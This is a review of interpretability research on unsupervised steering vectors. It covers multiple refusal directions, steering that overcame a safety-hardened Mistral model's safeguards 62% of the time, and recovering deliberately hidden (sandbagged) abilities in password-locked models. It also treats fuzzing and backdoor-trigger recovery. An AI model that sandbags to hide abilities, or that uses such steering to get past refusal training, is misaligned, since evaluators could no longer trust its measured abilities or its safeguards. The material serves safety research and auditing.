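Another commenter suggested that there might be one true coding direction and that all the vectors point slightly toward it. The alignment would have to be very slight, because the squared cosines between a set of perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1. For 800 vectors, the typical cosine can therefore be no more than 0.035, while a random vector in this model's 2,048 dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.022. If only this alignment mattered, random vectors about 60% longer should often make the model write code too. Nobody has reported that, although the search may also have picked vectors whose other components interfere unusually little.

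Mack's December vectors avoid some of these problems, because they all have the same length and the search that found them had no target behavior. In an exponential DCT trained on 8 instructions, 240 of the 512 vectors had a refusal score above 5, a threshold Mack describes as arbitrary. Each seemed to turn the model into a compliant assistant with slight variations, much like repeated samples from a single model that never refuses.

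So many near-duplicates are a drawback for an auditor because they leave fewer of the 512 units for anything unexpected. Mack wrote in a comment that, with at least ten prompts, the method is good at finding many vectors for the most salient concept in the data.

The 240 vectors partly overlap. The absolute cosine similarity between two of them averages 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with about 0.01 for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The matrix of vectors has a condition number of about 38, which is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any input. This ratio would be infinite if one vector were an exact linear combination of the others, so Mack counts more than 200 linearly independent directions.

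### Adding a direction and removing it

The 240 vectors could be noisy copies of one true direction, in which case averaging them should cancel the noise and give a better vector than any single copy. Mack tested this with a plain average and with the leading singular vector, which captures what the 240 have most in common. He rescaled both to the usual length.

He also tried directional ablation, which removes a direction instead of adding it. For a unit vector $r$, ablation replaces each activation $x$ with $x-r(r^\top x)$, which removes the component along $r$. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had used ablation to argue that a single direction controls refusal. They found the direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce activations along it, the model stopped refusing.

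| What Mack did | Single vectors, mean | Single vectors, best | Plain average | Leading singular vector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Added input directions | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Ablated input directions | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 | 6.78 |
| Ablated output directions | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 2.90 |

The combined vectors outperformed the typical single vector but not the best one when Mack added input directions, and outperformed even the best when he ablated them. He concluded that the model has one primary direction, which it normally uses to process harmful requests, and many secondary directions that can prevent refusal when someone adds them. This would reconcile his results with those of Arditi and colleagues, because removing a secondary direction would do little if the model doesn't normally use it.

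Ablating the output directions produced the same pattern with lower scores. In Mack's hypothetical refusal circuit, these directions would represent "should refuse request". He thinks they may instead capture a side effect of that decision, and cautions against assuming that a DCT's output directions represent the action itself. This is another reason not to read the hidden units as a list of the model's own circuits, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis of persistent shallow circuits.

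### Could they be copies after all?

Linear independence proves little here, because noisy copies are linearly independent too. Suppose each vector is

$$v_i=a\,d+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,n_i$$

where $d$ is the one true direction and $n_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Two such copies have a cosine of about $a^2$, so matching Mack's 0.36 requires $a=0.6$. The matrix of cosines among 240 copies then has ones on its diagonal and about 0.36 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is $1+239\times0.36\approx87$, and the others are about 0.64. The condition number is the square root of their ratio:

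$$\sqrt{87/0.64}\approx12$$

Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions aren't exactly perpendicular. Allowing for this lowers the smallest eigenvalue to about $0.64\,(1-\sqrt{240/4096})^2\approx0.37$ and raises the condition number to about 15. Mack's figure is 38, so his vectors are closer to being linearly dependent than these copies would be.

This calculation assumes that all the cosines are positive and that every copy is equally good. The second assumption is wrong for Mack's vectors, since equally good copies would give the cosines a standard deviation of about 0.01 instead of 0.19. Either copies of unequal quality, with $a$ mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, or several clusters of related vectors would produce roughly the right spread.

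Noisy copies would also explain the ablation results. If you ablate a copy with $a=0.6$, $1-a^2$, or 64%, of the signal along $d$ remains, so the model can probably still refuse. The average of 240 copies lines up almost perfectly with $d$, so ablating it leaves less than 1%. Ablation therefore gives good evidence for a primary direction but none for the secondary ones.

The case for secondary directions rests mainly on one comparison in the table, the best single vector's 14.19 against the average's 9.80. Mack says this is inconsistent with one true direction plus independent noise if you take the score at face value. However, 14.19 is the highest of 240 scores. The highest of 240 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a spread of 2.3 points between vectors would be enough to produce it. Some of that spread could come from components that make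 "Sure" more likely without having much to do with harmfulness. The figure is also well above the 8 or so that the selected vectors averaged in the main experiment, and Mack doesn't explain the difference. (Selection strengthens the ablation result, because there the average won against the best of 240.)

A more direct test would be to subtract the shared direction from each vector, restore the vector's original length, and see whether it still works. Mack didn't report this test. He proposed replacing groups of similar vectors with their average and checking whether the DCT then fits the model's second derivatives much worse. A much worse fit would mean that the differences between the vectors aren't just noise.

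Some better evidence for multiplicity came up in the comments on Mack's post. When he measured the output directions of the same 240 units, they were less similar to one another than the input directions, and their condition number was lower. A reader had predicted the opposite, that there would be fewer distinct output directions than input directions. Mack had expected this too, and the instability he saw when he made the outputs perpendicular had also suggested it.

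That is some evidence against the noisy-copies explanation. If ten layers dampen random noise, as Mack believes, 240 noisy copies of one direction should look more alike at layer 20 than at layer 10, but the directions looked less alike. This was a single run, and Mack said he would want several before drawing a conclusion.

### Refusal cones

Later work on other models also found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Unlike Mack, they looked specifically for refusal, using gradient descent to find directions that control it. Adding such a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, without changing its answers to harmless ones.

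Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for regions of directions that control refusal. A refusal cone contains every nonnegative weighted combination of a few perpendicular directions, and every direction inside it should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the researchers added dimensions, the worst directions in a cone became less effective, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell noticeably beyond four dimensions.

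Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual one, the usual one became weaker in later layers, and ablating the usual one also weakened the perpendicular one. So the fact that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's coding vectors are perpendicular at layer 8 doesn't show that they work through separate mechanisms.

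Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine with the model's activations unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to meet this standard as closely as possible, and found several that each reduced refusal far more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once reduced refusal further, and ablating four or more was more effective than ablating the usual single direction. Ablating several directions found by contrasting prompts, each from a different layer, produced no similar improvement.

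These findings suggest that there is more than one refusal direction. They also count against Mack's idea that ablation works only on a primary direction, since ablation worked on several directions here. But they don't support as many as 240 separate mechanisms. Each new independent direction was less effective than the last, either because the search was getting harder or because the model had few left. A handful of mechanisms, each surrounded by many noisy vectors, would fit both sets of results, including the wide spread in Mack's cosines.

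The count could still be too low. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions toward the same target answers, which they had generated with the usual refusal direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues also studied refusal in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, with a method for finding the concepts that must change for a model to behave differently. They fixed the number of concepts at two in advance, so their case study can't show how many there are.

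### A larger model and a hardened one

Mack spent a couple of hours testing the method on Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, which has 64 layers instead of 32. He kept the same settings, including the slice from layer 10 to layer 20, and trained on a single prompt asking how to make a bomb. The results looked similar. Several vectors made the assistant compliant, and others produced games and role-play. One made the model treat everything as music theory, so that a "bomb" became a powerful chord and identity theft meant borrowing another song's melody. Mack chose this example by hand. His impression was that larger models are better at rationalizing why they are discussing the steered topic.

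If a ten-layer slice is enough for deeper models, the compute needed for training won't have to grow as quickly with model size. The check is encouraging but informal, since Mack reported no scores for it. The slice also covers a different part of the computation in each model, ending less than a third of the way through the 32B model but almost two-thirds of the way through the 7B one.

Having several directions for harmful requests would matter most for safety training, because training that suppresses only the most prominent one may leave the others as a way around it. Mack tested a version of Mistral-7B that Zou and colleagues (2024) had hardened by training it to scramble its internal activations on harmful prompts. His best vector overcame the safeguards 62% of the time, compared with the 6.2% that Zou and colleagues had reported for an earlier attack on activations. The two figures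 may not be comparable, because Mack adjusted his settings to this model and didn't rerun the earlier attack on the same prompts with the same scoring.

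## Hidden abilities and comparisons with other methods

Mack's last experiment of December 2024 concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide an ability. Sandbagging is harder to notice than a refusal because the model just gives poor answers, and an evaluator may conclude that it can't do better.

### A password-locked math model

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tests ways of recovering hidden abilities. The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They can use the password to measure the full ability, so they know how much there is to recover.

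Mack used their locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. On MATH, a set of 12,500 math problems, it gets 65% right with the password. Without it, the model imitates the far smaller Pythia-1B and gets 3% right. Mack trained an exponential DCT on 8 of the questions with his standard settings, tried all 512 vectors on a validation set of 32 questions, and kept the most accurate one. On 100 test questions, that vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%. The share of the hidden ability it recovered is

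$$\frac{23-3}{65-3}=\frac{20}{62}\approx 32\%$$

With 100 questions, the standard error on 23% is $\sqrt{0.23\times0.77/100}$, or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 15% to 31%, which puts the share recovered between 19% and 46%, even if we treat the 3% and 65% as exact. The improvement is much too large to be luck, but the 32% is a rough figure. It may also understate what the DCT found, because with only 32 validation questions the standard error is over 7 points, and the vector that ranked first may not have been the best of the 512.

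Mack trained the DCT on questions without answers, but he needed the correct answers to 32 questions to choose a vector. An evaluator would have to suspect a hidden math ability before running this test. The experiment therefore shows that a DCT can bring out part of an ability the evaluator already suspects, which is easier than discovering an unexpected one.

### What fine-tuning recovers

Fine-tuning recovers much more if you have good worked solutions. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on a few high-quality solutions, without the password, accuracy on MATH came close to its level with the password. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the ability. A talk about the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, cites eight examples for MATH. Mack also trained on eight questions, but without solutions.

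Good solutions won't always be available, especially if the hidden ability exceeds what people can do. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from a weaker model, the locked models often fell well short of their full ability.

Mack's way of choosing a vector can be used when an evaluator can check answers but can't write good solutions. So can reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in code generation but did worse on MATH, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely produces a correct solution to reward.

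Steering might help with this. In one of their methods, expert iteration, the model writes 640 solutions per round and trains on the best 64. At 3% accuracy, about 19 of the 640 would be correct, so most of the 64 would be wrong. At 23%, about 147 would be correct, enough to fill all 64 places. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, a post about the same research, Roger and Greenblatt propose combining unsupervised behavior discovery with reinforcement learning on locked models, and write "we bet it works well". Mack didn't report trying this with a DCT.

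### Random noise

In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) tests fuzzing, which means adding noise to a model's weights or activations in the hope of revealing something it normally hides. On the locked math model, even the best of 100 random vectors gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token, and only a small improvement when it sampled tokens at random. Using noise to generate more varied solutions during expert iteration didn't help either.

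Roger's result provides a comparison with random vectors, which Mack hadn't reported for this model. It suggests that the rise to 23% came from the directions the DCT found rather than from disturbing the model in just any direction. The comparison is rough because Roger used fewer vectors and only 32 problems.

Roger called the early results of fuzzing lukewarm and the situation "especially dire for eliciting complex many-token behaviors". Mack replied that these behaviors were his current priority and pointed to the DCT result. This is a fair answer because solving a MATH problem usually takes many steps, but the vector left most of the ability hidden.

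Roger also compared noise vectors with those from Mack's spring method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, the prompt contained several multiplication problems with a square marking the correct option, then a final problem with the square on the wrong option. The model usually chose the marked option but gave some other reason. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often, and the spring method's vectors did so more efficiently. Roger counted an answer as honest if it contained the words "square" and "mark", so some confused answers may have counted too.

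Another test prompted the model to answer math questions like a toddler who can't count. Both kinds of vector improved accuracy clearly when the model answered immediately, but only moderately when it reasoned first.

These results are evidence against Mack's impression that random vectors of any length never produce interesting changes. Roger also found that effective learned vectors were much shorter than the random vectors, but sometimes made the model's output more erratic than random vectors eight times as long did.

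### Later work on withheld abilities

Later work confirmed that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities well, but also showed that an improvement can be hard to interpret. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build five models, some of which were sandbagging, and asked another team to identify which. Training on a single correct answer to an evaluation question fully restored the sandbagging models' performance, but it also improved some of the other models. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them.

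An improvement from a DCT vector would be just as ambiguous, because one of Mack's spring vectors greatly improved arithmetic in a model nobody had locked. An auditor who saw the math model go from 3% to 23% without knowing about the password could conclude that the model could do better, but not that someone had trained it to hide its ability.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven locked models by changing activations alone. They compared activations when the model answers honestly with activations when it sandbags, and took the average difference as a direction $v$ of length 1. Then they replaced each activation $x$ with

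$$x-(x^\top v)\,v+t\,v$$

where $t$ is the average position along $v$ when the model answers honestly. Directional ablation is the special case $t=0$.

Those figures are for multiple-choice questions, which are very different from MATH, so they aren't directly comparable with Mack's 32%. The method also needs examples of honest behavior, which Le and colleagues got from the locked models by supplying the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects to relying on the password, since an evaluator who knows it can simply use it. Its method instead writes the opening of the model's response and treats what follows as a rough substitute for honest behavior. A DCT needs no honest examples until you choose among its vectors.

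Le and colleagues also found that the locks have a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state sits at about −28 along $v$ and the unlocked state at about 68. As they moved the activations from the locked state to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near 31, and then rose sharply. Unlocking the model by adding a multiple of $v$ would therefore require moving the activations by about 59, and a shorter vector would do almost nothing, even in exactly the right direction.

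This could be a problem for DCTs, which add every vector at one length $R$, calibrated on random directions. If $R$ is too short to open the gate, the evaluator will discard the right direction along with the useless ones. Testing each vector at several lengths would reduce this risk. The lock on DeepSeek-Math-7B may work differently, but a gate that opens on only some questions could explain why Mack's vector recovered only part of the ability.

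Le and colleagues' fixed changes to the activations didn't restore coherent text in a locked model trained with circuit breaking, the same kind of training that Zou and colleagues had used to harden Mistral-7B. Mack's vector did restore coherent text in the hardened Mistral model, but that model had no hidden ability. Trying a DCT on Le and colleagues' locked model would show whether the different results come from the method or the model.

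### An outside comparison

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain the only published outside comparison that includes a DCT. It compares the researchers' own method, K-Steering, with two baselines, a DCT and contrastive activation addition (CAA). K-Steering trains a small classifier to recognize attributes such as tone from a model's activations, then shifts the activations at run time to raise the classifier's score for the desired attribute. CAA averages the difference in activations over 100 labeled pairs of responses.

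The tasks were to steer three models toward a given conversational tone and two of them toward a given debate style. For the DCT, the researchers trained 256 vectors without labels, then matched each tone or style to the vector that most increased a classifier's confidence in it. The scores below show how much each method raised the classifier's probability for a single tone or style, compared with the unsteered model.

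| Task and model | CAA | DCT | K-Steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tone, OLMo-2-7B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Tone, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tone, Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Debate style, OLMo-2-7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Debate style, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

The DCT matched or beat CAA in four of the five cases and lost to K-Steering in all five. This is encouraging for a method that isn't given the target tones or styles in advance. It did less well when the researchers averaged vectors to get several attributes at once, beating CAA in three of five cases with two attributes and two of five with three.

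In Oozeer and colleagues' tests of two tones at once in Mistral-7B, CAA scored 0.12, K-Steering 0.09 and the DCT 0.05. These results contradict their claim that K-Steering did best for every model and number of attributes, apart from one tie.

The DCT did worse on more familiar attributes. On TruthfulQA questions, it scored below CAA for all four attributes the researchers tried: 0.04 against 0.36 for bias, 0.11 against 0.37 for refusal, 0.35 against 0.41 for toxicity, and 0.31 against 0.49 for unhelpfulness. It also scored below CAA on 15 of 16 tones and styles when used to steer the model away from them. If the researchers steered away from these by ablating single DCT vectors, the low scores fit Mack's finding that ablating an average of many vectors works much better.

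These results are not a good test of Mack's recipe, because Oozeer and colleagues trained the DCT over the last five layers of each model. Mack's ten-layer slice began much earlier, and a vector added near the end of a model can affect only the few layers that remain. They also searched for the best layer for CAA and K-Steering but kept the DCT's slice fixed.

The scoring may also have favored the DCT because Oozeer and colleagues apparently used the same classifier to select its vectors and to score them. They checked some of the classifier's results with a language model, which picked the same winner in 10 of 15 cases, but the check covered only K-Steering and CAA.

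### Newer unsupervised methods

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for labels. Goyal and colleagues, who also studied refusal, argue that supervised methods favor concepts people already know how to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use. But their method needs a difference in behavior to explain, whereas a DCT can start from a few prompts without specifying a behavior.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a method that summarizes a model's internal state in 128 numbers, chosen to be useful for prediction. The method can also steer the model toward a cluster of similar states. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the unsteered model added them one by one, but steering it toward a cluster labeled "known formula retrieval" changed how it solved the problem. This steering works only if the prompt already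 makes the alternative available to the model. The method therefore seems less suited to finding behavior far outside the data, which is Mack's main goal.

The summary also didn't automatically capture the distinctions researchers cared about. In one detection task, the unsupervised version did better than chance, but adding a training objective for the distinction improved its performance. For steering, the researchers compared their method with an SAE. Even after heavier tuning, the SAE produced the desired way of handling ambiguity on only 20 of 33 prompts. They could run the same test with a DCT, which would also need only a few prompts to train.

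### Proposed uses

Mack acknowledged in a reply to a reader that his proposal for anomaly detection still needed testing. He also sketched a way to recover a backdoor's trigger. An auditor who has a vector that brings out the bad behavior could search for text that produces similar activations partway through the model. Mack thought this might be easier than searching for text that produces the bad output, because fewer layers separate the text from the target. He planned to start with vectors made from labeled examples, and didn't report any results.

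A commenter on Roger's post suggested using a second language model to score the steered outputs. The search could then look for vectors that make a model output the real reason for its answer, instead of those that cause the largest internal change. This would be slower, and somebody would have to decide in advance what to look for. It could also produce false confessions. Roger points out that a model under fuzzing may produce alarming text because of a real problem or just because fuzzing makes its outputs strange.

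Roger suggested training the model against alarming statements while the noise or vector is still in place. If the statement was meaningless, the training might only make the model a little more resistant to noise. If it came from a real problem, the training might reduce that problem. Roger proposed testing this on models with planted backdoors.

In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack said he planned to compare DCTs with CAA and other methods for overcoming refusal in a later post or paper. About nine months later, his Alignment Forum profile still listed only his two posts from 2024.
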